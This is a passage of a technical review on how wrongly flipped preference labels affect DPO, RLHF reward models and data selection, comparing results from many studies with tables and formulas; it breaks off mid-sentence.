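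The remaining differences are in the training. Luo and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$, which lets the policy move much further from the reference model, and made two passes over the data, so the policy was trained on every wrong label twice. The starting model probably matters as well. Their set-up comes from Cho and colleagues, who found that the 1.5B model before DPO won only 21.6% of UltraFeedback comparisons against the same model after one pass of DPO. Preference training had therefore improved the model a great deal, and a fall from 50% to 34.5% undoes roughly half of that improvement.

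Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by contrast, was already a finished chat model before the experiment. Nishimori and colleagues report no result for the model before DPO, so the drop from 60.3 to 55.5 could be a small part of what DPO had added or most of it. The choice of judge could also make the drop smaller. GPT-4o-mini applies its own standard of helpfulness, so answers that are good for reasons unrelated to the preference labels will keep winning however many labels are flipped.

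### Different datasets, same starting model

*The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) compared datasets by training the same starting model, Zephyr-7B, with DPO on data from three sources. GAIR has 5,240 conversations from the website Chatbot Arena, labelled once by the site's users and once by GPT-4-Turbo. UltraFeedback supplied 61,135 pairs, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), built from Reddit posts and comments, supplied 100,000. GPT-4 then scored each model's answers to MT-Bench from 1 to 10. The starting model scored 6.753.

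| Labels flipped | GAIR, GPT-4-Turbo labels | GAIR, human labels | UltraFeedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.994 | 6.722 | 7.225 | 6.441 |
| 5% | 6.956 | 6.759 | 6.872 | 6.453 |
| 25% | 7.013 | 6.731 | 6.691 | 6.272 |
| 50% | 7.081 | 6.703 | 6.403 | 6.244 |
| 75% | 6.984 | 6.584 | 5.928 | 5.664 |

(For UltraFeedback and SHP, the paper lists the scores in the third row under 25% in one place and 20% in another.)

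On UltraFeedback, clean labels raised the score by almost half a point, but flipping labels erased that gain, and by the third row the model was worse than before DPO. Random labels made it worse still, as in the T5 experiment. The decline followed a different pattern from the one with T5, though. The first 5% of flips lowered the score by 0.35 points, about twice as much as the next 15 or 20 percentage points did. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so this may be partly due to chance.

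On GAIR, the scores barely changed, but this isn't good evidence that DPO tolerates noise well when the dataset is small and carefully chosen. In the bottom row, 75% of labels are flipped, so $1-2\epsilon$ is −0.5 and the average signal points towards the worse responses. A model that had learned from the direction of the labels should have ended up below its starting score of 6.753, yet with GPT-4-Turbo's labels it scored 6.984. That small gain must have come from something other than which response was labelled better. Since even clean labels taught the model nothing measurable, this experiment can't show how much wrong ones would harm it.

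### How separation and sample size limit the damage

Im and Li developed a theory of when label noise matters. They define risk as the share of new pairs that a model ranks the wrong way round after training on data with randomly flipped labels. Guessing would give a risk of 50%.

The theory simplifies the problem by making each response a single token, such as "yes" or "no". The model turns each prompt into an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers scaled to length one. The embeddings form two clusters, one for prompts where people prefer "yes" and one for prompts where they prefer "no". The angle between the clusters' centres is $2\phi$, and $\gamma$ measures how tight each cluster is. The proof covers only early training, before the boundary between "yes" and "no" has moved far from the direction the first step gave it.

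That first direction is the difference between the average embedding of prompts labelled "yes" and the average of those labelled "no". Random flips mix the two groups, which multiplies the difference by $1-2\epsilon$. Apart from sampling error, its direction stays the same, so the model still divides the prompts in the right place.

In its short form, the theorem states that with $N$ pairs and a noise rate of at most

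$$\frac12 - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

the risk is very probably below

$$c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $C$ depends on how well the clusters are separated. The second formula doesn't contain the noise rate. Below the threshold, then, noise costs almost nothing, and the threshold moves towards 50% as the data grow. If the clusters are loose or close together, the threshold is low and noise starts to hurt early.

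Solving the first formula for $N$ shows what noise costs in data. Logarithms aside, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2(1-2\epsilon)^2}$$

Compared with clean labels, this means about 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% noise, 6.3 times as many at 30%, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. The square arises because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so a signal half as strong requires four times as many. The same holds for small $\gamma$, so clusters half as tight also require four times as many pairs.

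Im and Li first checked the pattern on simulated embeddings, where accuracy withstood more noise when the clusters were tighter or there were more samples. They then trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO for two passes, raising the noise rate from 0% to 50% in steps of five points and averaging over ten runs. They used Anthropic's sets of short statements that test whether a model shows a given trait, which have much less label noise than HH-RLHF before any is added. Statements about a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between parties that cannot communicate) formed two well-separated groups inside the model, and accuracy on them stayed high up to a larger noise rate. The groups lay closer together for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, and accuracy on these began to decline steadily at a lower noise rate.

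Separation also depends on the model. For the safety statements, the distance between the average embeddings of the two groups was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Robustness to flipped labels increased in the same order. This suggests that separation makes a model more robust, but other advantages of larger or better-tuned models could also explain the result, and three models are too few to tell these effects apart.

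The theorem works better as an explanation than as a forecast. Its conditions require $\cos\phi$ to be below $\frac{\gamma}{5(\gamma+2)}$, which is always less than 0.2, so the cluster centres must be more than 156° apart, almost on opposite sides of the sphere. They also require $\tan\phi$ to be at most $\sqrt{\log N}$, which means the dataset must have more than 26 billion pairs. In the measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, the group averages were only 5.1 and 18.3 apart for the two traits, while a typical embedding had a length of about 140. If both figures are on the same scale, the groups were roughly 2° and 8° apart. The experiments still match the theorem's general pattern, even though they are well outside the range that the proof covers.

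These accuracy curves also come from an easier test than a win rate. The models had to rank two very short answers, and nobody compared text that the models wrote themselves. A policy can rank pairs correctly and still write worse answers after training, so the flat part of the curves doesn't imply that wrong labels would do as little harm to a chat model.

### Errors that share a pattern

The $1-2\epsilon$ rule assumes that wrong labels are scattered evenly. Suppose 20% of all labels are wrong, but all the errors fall in the third of pairs where a confident answer contains a false claim. Labellers then get 60% of those pairs wrong, so $1-2\epsilon$ is −0.2 there and the average signal favours the false answers. More data of the same kind would only strengthen the model's preference for them.

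Luo and colleagues simulated this contrast with a simple linear model of preferences at noise rates from 10% to 40%. They flipped labels either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, DPO's angular error, the angle between the learned and true directions, was about 0.15 in both designs. It rose to 0.38 with random flips and to 0.59 with flips tied to the feature.

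This limits how far one can generalise the finding that the kind of noise hardly matters. The three kinds of noise in the 2024 study were either fully random or dependent on the difference in quality between the responses, and none favoured a particular type of answer. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average noise rate when some pairs are noisier than others, but the simulation suggests that using the average is safe only if the noisier pairs have nothing else in common.

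A labeller's preference for whichever response comes first is less harmful. Nishimori and colleagues prove that errors which depend on position have the same effect on the training loss as flipping every label with equal probability, set to the average error rate. In practice, this holds only if the order of the responses is unrelated to their content. If one model's answers always come first, a bias towards the first position becomes a bias towards that model's style. Nishimori and colleagues also acknowledge that real noise depends on the pair being compared.

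Newer experiments have begun to include such dependence in the flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a separate noise model to estimate how likely each pair is to be mislabelled, then flips the pairs whose probability exceeds a threshold. It sets the overall share of flips in advance and tests on data without injected noise.

### Human labels against GPT-4 labels

If wrong labels do this much harm, a more consistent labeller should produce a better model. GAIR allows a direct test because its pairs each have both a human and a GPT-4-Turbo label. Devanathan and colleagues found that DPO on GPT-4-Turbo's labels produced a model that scored 6.994 on MT-Bench, while DPO on the human labels produced one that scored 6.722, slightly below the starting model.

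GPT-4 also judged the answers, and may have favoured the model trained on labels from its successor, GPT-4-Turbo. To check, the researchers had three in-house annotators compare the two models' answers blind. By majority vote, the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels won 63 of 160 comparisons and the other won 46, with 51 ties. This agrees with GPT-4's judgement, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

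Changing $\beta$ affected the score more than changing the source of the labels. With $\beta$ lowered from 0.1 to 0.00625, the model trained on human labels scored 7.184, higher than the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels at the default setting. The researchers didn't tune $\beta$ for the GPT-4-Turbo labels. Flipping even half of those labels didn't change the score, so the original lead of the model trained on them is hard to attribute to a lower share of wrong labels.

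On the human labels, the training loss at the default $\beta$ fell to 0.031, which means that the policy gave each recorded label a probability of about 97%. Chatbot Arena users agree with one another far less often than that, so the policy must have memorised many individual labels, including mistaken ones.

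## Does a separate reward model absorb wrong labels?

A separate reward model absorbs wrong labels to some extent. Reward models trained on some datasets still rank most pairs correctly when 30% of the labels are flipped at random, but models trained on others lose much of their accuracy. DPO also works fairly well with moderate random noise, and no published experiment seems to show that RLHF degrades less than DPO when both train on the same wrong labels. In the experiment that most clearly favours RLHF, every label was correct and only the writing varied.

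### What the extra stage changes

The reward-model loss and the DPO loss are the same logistic function of a margin, so random label flips shrink the reward model's score gaps just as they shrink DPO's margins. Both methods therefore average over labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) formalises this similarity for linear models by reducing learning from noisy labels in both RLHF and DPO to estimating the parameters of a logistic regression.

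If a labeller accidentally picks the blunt reply to the panicking speaker, DPO makes that exact text more probable. In RLHF, the reward model may memorise the same mistake, but this affects the policy only if the policy generates similar text.

A separate reward model protects only against isolated labelling mistakes. When errors share a pattern, the reward model learns the pattern, and reinforcement learning then spreads it to answers that no labeller saw. RLHF also trains on fresh responses, which cover what the policy actually writes. This helps regardless of label errors, so better results from RLHF than from DPO would not prove that RLHF handles wrong labels better.

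*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a separate reward model does make better use of limited data than DPO. The true reward in this case depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, a reward model constrained to use few features has an error of order $k \log d / n$, whereas DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, these are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. DPO lacks the advantage because it expresses the reward through the policy's probabilities, which distorts the reward's simple structure.

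The theory covers the ordinary randomness of the Bradley–Terry model but not flipped labels, and standard reward-model training doesn't impose the constraint. The advantage can also reverse. If the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward but the policy can represent the best behaviour, DPO does at least as well as RLHF with unlimited data. Reward models are often smaller than policies. Shi and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, which has a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

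### Accuracy under flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four datasets with a growing share of the labels flipped at random. The table shows what percentage of its peak accuracy each model kept when 30% of labels were flipped. LMSYS is a set of preferences from Chatbot Arena users.

| Training data | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
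|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 92.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| LMSYS | 94.9 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6 | 94.4 | 84.9 | 90.7 |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant", but percentages of peak accuracy make the losses look small because guessing already gets half of all pairs right. If peak accuracy were 68%, guessing would still score 74% of the peak. With that peak, the 78.9% for Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF would be an accuracy of about 54%, and the 92.7% for the chat version would be about 63%. The chat version had already gone through RLHF on part of HH-RLHF, which may have made it less sensitive to the flipped labels.

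Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) report accuracy directly in *Two Minds Better Than One*. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets, including the carefully curated Skywork-Reward, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs from varied sources.

| Training data | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
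| Skywork-Reward | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

The HH-RLHF model's accuracy hardly changed, while the Skywork model went from best to worst. The HH-RLHF model kept 87% of its accuracy above the 50% that guessing achieves, and the Skywork model kept 31%. This counts against a suggestion by Shen and colleagues that better datasets tolerate more noise. Accuracy that barely moves may mean that the model had learned little that transferred to the benchmark. The HH-RLHF model's accuracy fell further on held-out pairs from its own dataset, from 68.1% to 60.0%.

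Zhang and colleagues also trained DPO policies on flipped HH-RLHF labels, and DPO too lost very little when 20% of the labels were flipped. With ties counted as half a win, its win rate fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness.

### Why calibration improved

The reward models in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* became less confident as the noise increased, with predicted probabilities moving towards 0.5, as the formula for random flips predicts. With 30% of labels flipped, a preference that 95% of people share appears in the labels as 68%. The score gap that fits the labels therefore falls from 2.94 to 0.75, but the better response still ranks first.

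Shen and colleagues then measured expected calibration error, which compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. They sorted the test pairs into bins by the predicted probability that the first response was better, and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of pairs, conf is the average prediction in the bin, and acc is the share of its pairs in which the first response really was the preferred one. They entered every pair in both orders. If the chosen response always came first, "first" would always be the right answer, and only a model that was certain about every pair could reach zero error.

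For UltraFeedback, the calibration error on RewardBench fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The original model must have been overconfident on the whole, since moving its predictions towards 0.5 brought them closer to its real accuracy. For example, if a model predicts 0.95 on a group of pairs and is right on 77% of them, the gap is 0.18. If noisy training lowers the prediction to 0.68 and the accuracy to 75%, the gap shrinks to 0.07, even though the model makes more mistakes.

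In the extreme case, a model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has a calibration error of zero, but it would be useless for RLHF because it gives all responses to a prompt the same score.

### Stable accuracy and unstable scores

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. If label noise divided every score by four, the best policy would be the same as with a $\beta$ four times as large, and a developer could compensate by lowering $\beta$. But random errors in the scores needn't shrink along with the gaps between responses' scores.

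Suppose a reward model's score differences have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a pair on which 60% of people agree, the correct gap is 0.41, and the model ranks the pair wrongly about 9% of the time. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the gap shrinks to 0.16 and the error rate rises to about 30%. For a pair on which 95% agree, the error rate stays below 1% even after the flips. Accuracy on a test set of clear pairs would therefore barely change, but a policy's responses to the same prompt are often similar, so reinforcement learning relies on close comparisons. Smaller score differences can also slow training.

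In practice, the errors seem to grow. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. From the start of PPO, the five models' scores for the policy's responses differed from one another much more when 25% of the labels were wrong than when all were correct.

Coste and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates many responses and the reward model picks one. Using five reward models instead of one improved results by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The larger gain with noisy labels suggests that a single reward model had not absorbed the wrong ones. The noise also left single reward models prone to over-optimisation.

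*Secrets of RLHF* examines how label errors in a real dataset affect the policy. Wang and colleagues measured preference strength by the average score difference from their ten reward models. They divided the HH-RLHF training pairs into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each group. The models trained on the two weakest groups did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Reversing the labels in the two weakest groups produced much better models.

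They then trained reward models on the full dataset and used each for PPO without a KL penalty, which might have hidden differences between them. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's divergence from its starting point rose rapidly and erratically late in training. The perplexity of its text, a measure of how improbable a language model finds it, also fluctuated. For three other reward models, they reversed or softened the suspect labels, and the divergence then rose steadily. A fourth kept the original labels but used a larger target margin for pairs with stronger preferences, and training with it was as unstable as with the ordinary model. This suggests that the suspect labels caused the instability.

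GPT-4-turbo rated the policies trained with all four modified reward models clearly better than the policy trained with the ordinary one on prompts that invited harmful answers, and somewhat better on ordinary requests. The fourth model's policy also improved on harmful prompts, so correcting labels can't explain all of the improvement in quality, though it does seem to explain the steadier training.

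Zhang and colleagues kept PPO's usual KL penalty and found a similar benefit from selecting pairs instead of correcting them. They trained one reward model on all of HH-RLHF and another on half as many pairs, all with consistently low training loss. On helpfulness, the policy trained with the full-data reward model won 32.0% of comparisons and lost 25.0%, while the policy trained with the selected-data reward model won 40.7% and lost 21.6%. On harmlessness, wins rose from 40.3% to 64.3%. Selecting for low loss filters out close pairs as well as mislabelled ones, so removing wrong labels may account for only part of the gain.

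### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

*Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) cleaned HH-RLHF by having GPT-4 judge each pair four times. GPT-4 contradicted the recorded label at least three times on 20,938 of 76,256 training pairs (27%), close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues estimated from reward models. Some contradictions may be due to the instructions, since GPT-4 had to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while the crowdworkers judged one at a time. Liu and colleagues also removed 3,604 pairs with empty, identical or toxic responses or an evenly split verdict.

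DPO did better when trained on the cleaned data. The reward model Starling-34B scored the policies' answers to a mixed set of prompts, and the average score rose from −10.1 to −9.4 for the policy based on Pythia-2.8B and from −9.3 to −9.0 for the one based on LLaMA-7B. There is no matching result for RLHF, because Liu and colleagues did not train reward models on both versions of the data and compare the resulting policies. They ran PPO on Alpaca-7B with four existing reward models of about the same size, and human judges compared the policies' answers with the chosen responses in the dataset.

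| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned test pairs | Policy's wins | Policy's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80% | 2% |

More accurate reward models generally led to better policies, but accuracy only roughly predicted how good the policy would be. Ziya and Pythia differ by less than two points in accuracy, yet their policies' win rates differ by 22 points. Beaver ranked pairs worse than chance, but its policy still won twice as often as it lost, probably because Alpaca-7B was already good at answering these prompts. The four reward models also differ in ways other than label quality. The policies trained with them converged at similar speeds.

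*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found an even weaker relationship with a larger policy, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2. Training the reward model on a broader mix of datasets raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average over 11 benchmarks fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 62.8, mostly through better results in mathematics. The average includes tests of factual knowledge, which preference tuning hardly affects, so it may hide improvements in chat.

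### An experiment on badly written responses

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with PPO on data of different quality. The policy had 160 million parameters and the reward model 70 million. For the high-quality dataset, the starting model generated 16 responses to each prompt. A gold reward model picked the best as the chosen response, and the rejected response was drawn at random from the other 15. For the low-quality dataset, the starting model generated only two responses to each prompt, and the gold reward model picked the better one. A mixed dataset contained equal numbers of high-quality and low-quality pairs.

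Averaged over five runs, DPO did worse on the mixed dataset than on the high-quality one, while PPO did about equally well on both. Overall, however, PPO's gold reward was comparable to DPO's.

"Quality" here means how good the response texts are. The gold reward model supplied all the labels and also scored the trained policies, so neither dataset contained wrong labels by that standard. Morimura and colleagues attribute DPO's worse result to the constraint that probabilities must add up to one. When the chosen response is weak, raising its probability leaves less for better responses. A reward model avoids this problem because it only ranks the responses. But if the label is wrong, the reward model learns the wrong order too, so the result doesn't carry over to label errors.

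The experiment also varied how clearly the chosen and rejected responses differed in quality. If the gold scores follow a normal distribution, the average chosen response is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in the high-quality data and 0.56 in the low-quality data. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses is also larger in the high-quality data, at 1.88 standard deviations compared with 1.13. DPO may therefore have benefited from clearer pairs as well as better text. The models were also tiny, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison with PPO on the 1.4-billion-parameter policy they used in later experiments.

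### PPO and DPO on the same data

Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods at a more realistic size. For each of five datasets, they trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO and with PPO, using the same labelled pairs (at most 60,908 per dataset) for DPO and for PPO's reward model. The table shows average scores on the 11 benchmarks. The model scored 56.8 before preference training.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
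|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO led DPO by 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered much more, as DPO's scores alone varied by 6.3 points across datasets. If PPO's advantage came mainly from absorbing wrong labels, its lead should be large on HH-RLHF, where several studies have found a high noise rate, but its lead was smallest there. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the datasets differ in many other ways and nobody has measured their noise against a common standard.

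The pattern across skills suggests other causes. PPO gained most in coding, by 2.9 points on average, and lost 2.5 points in truthfulness. PPO-trained models were also far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain their gains in reasoning.

Training on Chatbot Arena preferences lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers, which would mean that many labels shared the same undesirable tendency. Safety fell less with PPO than with DPO, but PPO's reward model still passed much of that preference on to the policy.

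No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared PPO and DPO on the same deliberately mislabelled data with models of at least 13 billion parameters. Recent work on label noise has mostly compared DPO with its own variants. *When Human Preferences Flip*, for example, tests DPO, SimPO (a variant without a reference model) and several losses designed to resist wrong labels, but not PPO. DPO and SimPO deteriorated fastest as the share of flipped labels grew.

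## Do clear-cut pairs teach more than close calls?

Models usually learn more from clear-cut pairs than from close calls, though the very clearest pairs seem to add little. In several experiments, models improved when researchers dropped the pairs with small quality gaps or those that were hardest for a model to learn. One method from 2025 instead keeps only the pairs that seem hardest for an already tuned model, and its reported gains are modest. The results are hard to compare because a pair that is clear to a judge can still be hard for a model.

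### The case for each side

Suppose 95% of people prefer the warm reply to an insult, but only 55% prefer it to a slightly reworded copy. If each label comes from one random person, the formula for the average push in DPO becomes

$$p - \sigma(m)$$

where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the better response and $m$ is the policy's margin. At the start of training $m = 0$, so the push is 0.45 for the clear pair and 0.05 for the close one. One label on the clear pair therefore carries nine times as much signal.

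The clear pair loses its advantage as the margin grows. Its push falls to 0.07 at a margin of 2 and to zero at 2.94. The pair may also teach nothing useful. DPO measures the margin relative to the reference model, so even a chat model that never insults anyone starts with a margin of zero and is trained to avoid insults it wouldn't have produced. By this reasoning, the best pairs are those on which people agree and from which the model still has something to learn.

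### Dropping the hardest pairs

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) measures a pair's difficulty by how long a model takes to learn it. The paper is by Gao, Li and colleagues, a different team from Gao, Alon and Metzler, who ran the T5 experiments. A pair's learned step is the earliest training step after which the policy's margin on it stays above 0.4. Gao, Li and colleagues used 300 held-out pairs, so the result couldn't depend on when a pair came up in training. The pairs passed the threshold in much the same order across 40 runs, with four models and ten samples of training data for each, so some pairs are consistently harder than others.

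Finding the learned step means testing the model after every update, so the researchers also used validation loss, which takes less compute. They split the dataset in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half, and computed each pair's DPO loss under the model that had not seen it. They did this for three random splits and averaged each pair's three losses. Validation loss and the learned step correlated at 0.92–0.93.

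They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7K, a smaller and more carefully curated dataset. When they sorted the pairs from easy to hard, performance declined once training reached the hard ones. Training on only the easiest 50–60% in random order worked about as well as sorted training had before the decline, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out hard pairs rather than from the order.

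Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The table compares it with ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts, judged against GPT-4-Turbo's answers), Arena-Hard (500 difficult prompts) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
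|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 10.4 | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 28.9 | 27.1 | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 15.5 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 25.3 | 24.9 | 24.1 | 48.8 |

Gao and colleagues report gains of 9–16 points in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2. With length control, the gains are 7 and 12 points, and the researchers acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. They took the DPO scores from an earlier paper, and they chose to keep 50% of the data after seeing results on the same 805 prompts, although with a different judge. Both choices could make the gains look larger than they are.

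All four models scored lower on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO, probably in part because many of the hard pairs involve calculation. Mistral's score also dropped steeply because it often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought its score back up to 28.6.

### Are hard pairs just mislabelled?

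To test whether label errors explained the harm, the researchers flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla-7K and trained Mistral-7B again. Performance still fell when training reached the hard pairs, so they concluded that mislabelling was not the main cause.

Flipping all the hard labels didn't help, but that only rules out the possibility that most of them were wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping them all would make 70% wrong. A second experiment, on UltraFeedback, is more informative because it flipped only the labels that ArmoRM, a strong reward model, contradicted. Mistral's length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1 to 15.4 and Llama's from 18.2 to 19.1, far less than with Selective DPO. However, this correction depended on how well ArmoRM could identify wrong labels.

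The pairs suggest that there are two kinds of hard example. Those around the 60% mark in Argilla-7K, where performance began to fall, had correct labels but required skills such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. The hardest pairs often looked mislabelled. In one, the user asked only for punctuation. The rejected response supplied it, while the chosen response also added a paragraph of travel writing.

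Larger models did best with more of the hard pairs included. With Qwen-2.5 models trained on Argilla-7K, the best share of the data to keep was 64% at 3 billion parameters, 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. These figures are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model. Gao and colleagues take the trend as evidence that hard pairs exceed a small model's capacity. The examples fit that explanation, since a correct but difficult sum, unlike a wrong label, can become useful to a larger model. However, larger models may also withstand wrong labels better, which would raise the best share too.

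### Keeping only the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) give nearly the opposite advice in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They use a preference-tuned Llama-3-8B model to compute an implicit reward margin for every pair, then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins.

They justify this with the DPO gradient. Among pairs that the policy ranks correctly, the gradient gives the most weight to those with a margin near zero, which are also the pairs the policy is least certain about. But these are the selecting model's margins, and the new model starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so the argument works only if the same pairs are hard for both models.

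The selection rule also doesn't quite match the argument. Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable, but they rank pairs by signed margin, so a pair at −5 is selected before a pair at 0. If the selecting model ranks more than 10% of pairs opposite to their labels, every selected pair has a negative margin. This is quite likely, given how noisy and disputed preference labels are.

They used the method to train Tülu 3 8B with DPO on four datasets. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as judge.

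| Dataset | Smallest-margin 10% | Random 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

Models trained on the smallest-margin pairs scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than models trained on a random tenth of the data. Each lead is no larger than the sampling error expected from 805 prompts, but all four favour the smallest-margin pairs. On Skywork, the random tenth also beat the full dataset, so part of the smallest-margin pairs' advantage over it is unrelated to difficulty.

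Selective DPO did no better than random selection, but the comparison is unfair to it. Gao and colleagues kept half of the data and found that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest ones and hurts performance. The baseline is also described as selecting pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues ranked pairs by validation loss.

On all four datasets, reward models trained on the tenth of pairs with the smallest margins had higher average scores than those trained on a random tenth. On three of the datasets, they scored slightly lower than models trained on all pairs. The loss was large on RewardBench's reasoning pairs when the training data came from Skywork: accuracy was 61%, compared with 63% for a random tenth and 84% for all pairs.

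### One pair, opposite decisions

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example of a pair that is extremely clear-cut by one measure and very hard by another. The reward model that labelled the pair scored the chosen response 6.2 above the rejected one, which is a preference of 99.8% under the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy's implicit margin on the same pair was −5.5, so it gave the label a probability of only 0.4%, for a DPO loss of 5.5. In this case the policy was right, because the rejected response contained the correct answer.

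Applied to these two numbers, the selection rules disagree:

| Rule | Value for this pair | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Keep large reward-model margins | 6.2 | Keep |
| Keep low DPO loss, as in Selective DPO | 5.5 | Drop |
| Keep small signed implicit margins, as Qi and colleagues do | −5.5 | Keep |
| Keep implicit margins close to zero | 5.5 | Drop |
| Keep high alignment potential | 0.7 | Drop |

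Huang and colleagues propose the last rule. At DPO's optimum, the implicit margin equals the true difference in reward, so they subtract the size of the policy's current margin from the size of the reward model's margin to estimate how much is left to learn. The pair's score of $6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7$ is below the dataset's average of about 1.3. If they had kept the signs, the score would have been $6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7$, nearly seven times the corresponding average, and this mislabelled pair would have ranked among the most valuable. When they selected the top tenth of the dataset both ways, GPT-4 agreed with the labels much more often on the pairs chosen without signs. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B models trained on the top 40% by the unsigned score also did better than those trained on pairs chosen by either margin alone.

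Different measures of how clear-cut a pair is often disagree. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and those from an external reward model, and some pairs were strongly positive on one measure and strongly negative on the other. Gao and colleagues also found that pairs that were easy, medium and hard to learn had heavily overlapping margins, whether ArmoRM or GPT-4 assigned them.

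### Wide gaps and uniform gaps

The evidence mostly favours pairs with wide gaps when the gap is measured by a judge's scores. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) split UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' AI ratings and trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Wide-gap pairs gave higher reward accuracy and larger margins, while narrow-gap pairs led to worse alignment. But wide gaps often come with better-written chosen responses, which may explain part of the benefit.

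Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, asked whether the gaps should also be uniform. Most pairs have one hard label, whereas an ideal loss would weight both possible labels by how often people choose them. For the mean squared difference between the two losses, they derive

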